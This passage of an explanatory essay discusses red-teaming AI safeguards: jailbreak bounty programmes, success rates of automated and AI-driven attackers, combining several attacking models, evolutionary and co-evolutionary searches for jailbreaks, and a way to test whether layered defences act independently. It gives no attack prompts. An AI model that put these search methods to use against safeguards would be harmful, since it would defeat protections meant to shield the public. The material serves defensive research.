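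OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. An attack could therefore keep working on one company's model long after another company has fixed the weakness, which would leave attackers with the weaker practice targets they need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would notify every affected company and publish how long fixes take. The public cannot currently compare repair times across companies, so the one-day repair may be far from typical.

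### AI systems as attackers

AI can speed up both attackers and defenders, but most measurements so far concern attackers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites data on 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, so automation may not account for the whole gap. The paper also cites a benchmark on which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges. On difficult challenges, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

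Jain and colleagues measured how much AI attackers gain from repeated attempts. The attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first try, and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds, in which they could read each reply and change their approach. Much of this gain could come from persistence rather than adaptation, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The defending agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not recognise a returning attacker.

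Three leading AI models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A varied pathogen population has a similar advantage over a uniform one. A developer who tests layered safeguards with only one attacking model could therefore miss more than half of the attacks that several models would find.

Faster attackers don't necessarily make layers less durable in the long run, because developers can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before release. Davies has seen both sides improve over two years. His team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and it has still broken every system it has tested. But automation shortens the time available for repair. If an AI attacker can finish in an hour a search that used to take a person a week, a fix that takes a day will no longer come in time.

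### Searches that use mutation and selection

Some programs do evolve attacks or defences by imitating natural selection, and Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey them in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*. Such a program scores each candidate in a population, keeps the better ones, and alters or combines them to make new candidates. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search for jailbreaks, which Davies and colleagues analysed with the Price equation, also works by selection.

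Unlike a fungus, these programs have designers who choose what to select for. Some programs score each attack on both success and stealth, and keep a range of attacks that balance the two differently. That makes them a promising way to look for trade-offs.

In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose letting jailbreaks and safeguards adapt to each other. They would keep a population of each and alternate between them, improving one while the other stays fixed. Every jailbreak would be tested against every safeguard, because a defence trained only against the best current attack may fail against a different one. They adapt the method from war games and report no results for AI. Each round would require many calls to a language model. The process would also produce strong jailbreaks, so they recommend restricting access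 to them.

For developers who retrain their safeguards, an animal's immune system may be a closer comparison than a crop, because it also learns. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *R2AI*, where they propose AI systems that keep learning from simulated attacks. They also point out that the comparison is limited, because living things can recover from some failures, while a single failure of an advanced AI system might be catastrophic and irreversible.

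Raj and Deb also propose a measure that could test the crop prediction. It compares attacks' success rate on an undefended model with their success rate after attackers and defenders have both adapted. The difference estimates how much the safeguards reduce attackers' success.

A developer could measure adapted attacks' success against each layer alone and then against the stack. Suppose attacks succeed 95% of the time with no safeguards and, after adaptation, 65% of the time against either of two layers alone. If the layers acted independently, attacks should succeed about 44% of the time against both. A result of 20% would suggest that evading one layer makes the other harder to evade, provided the attackers had enough rounds to finish their search. A result near 65% would suggest that the same changes defeat both layers, so the second adds almost no protection.
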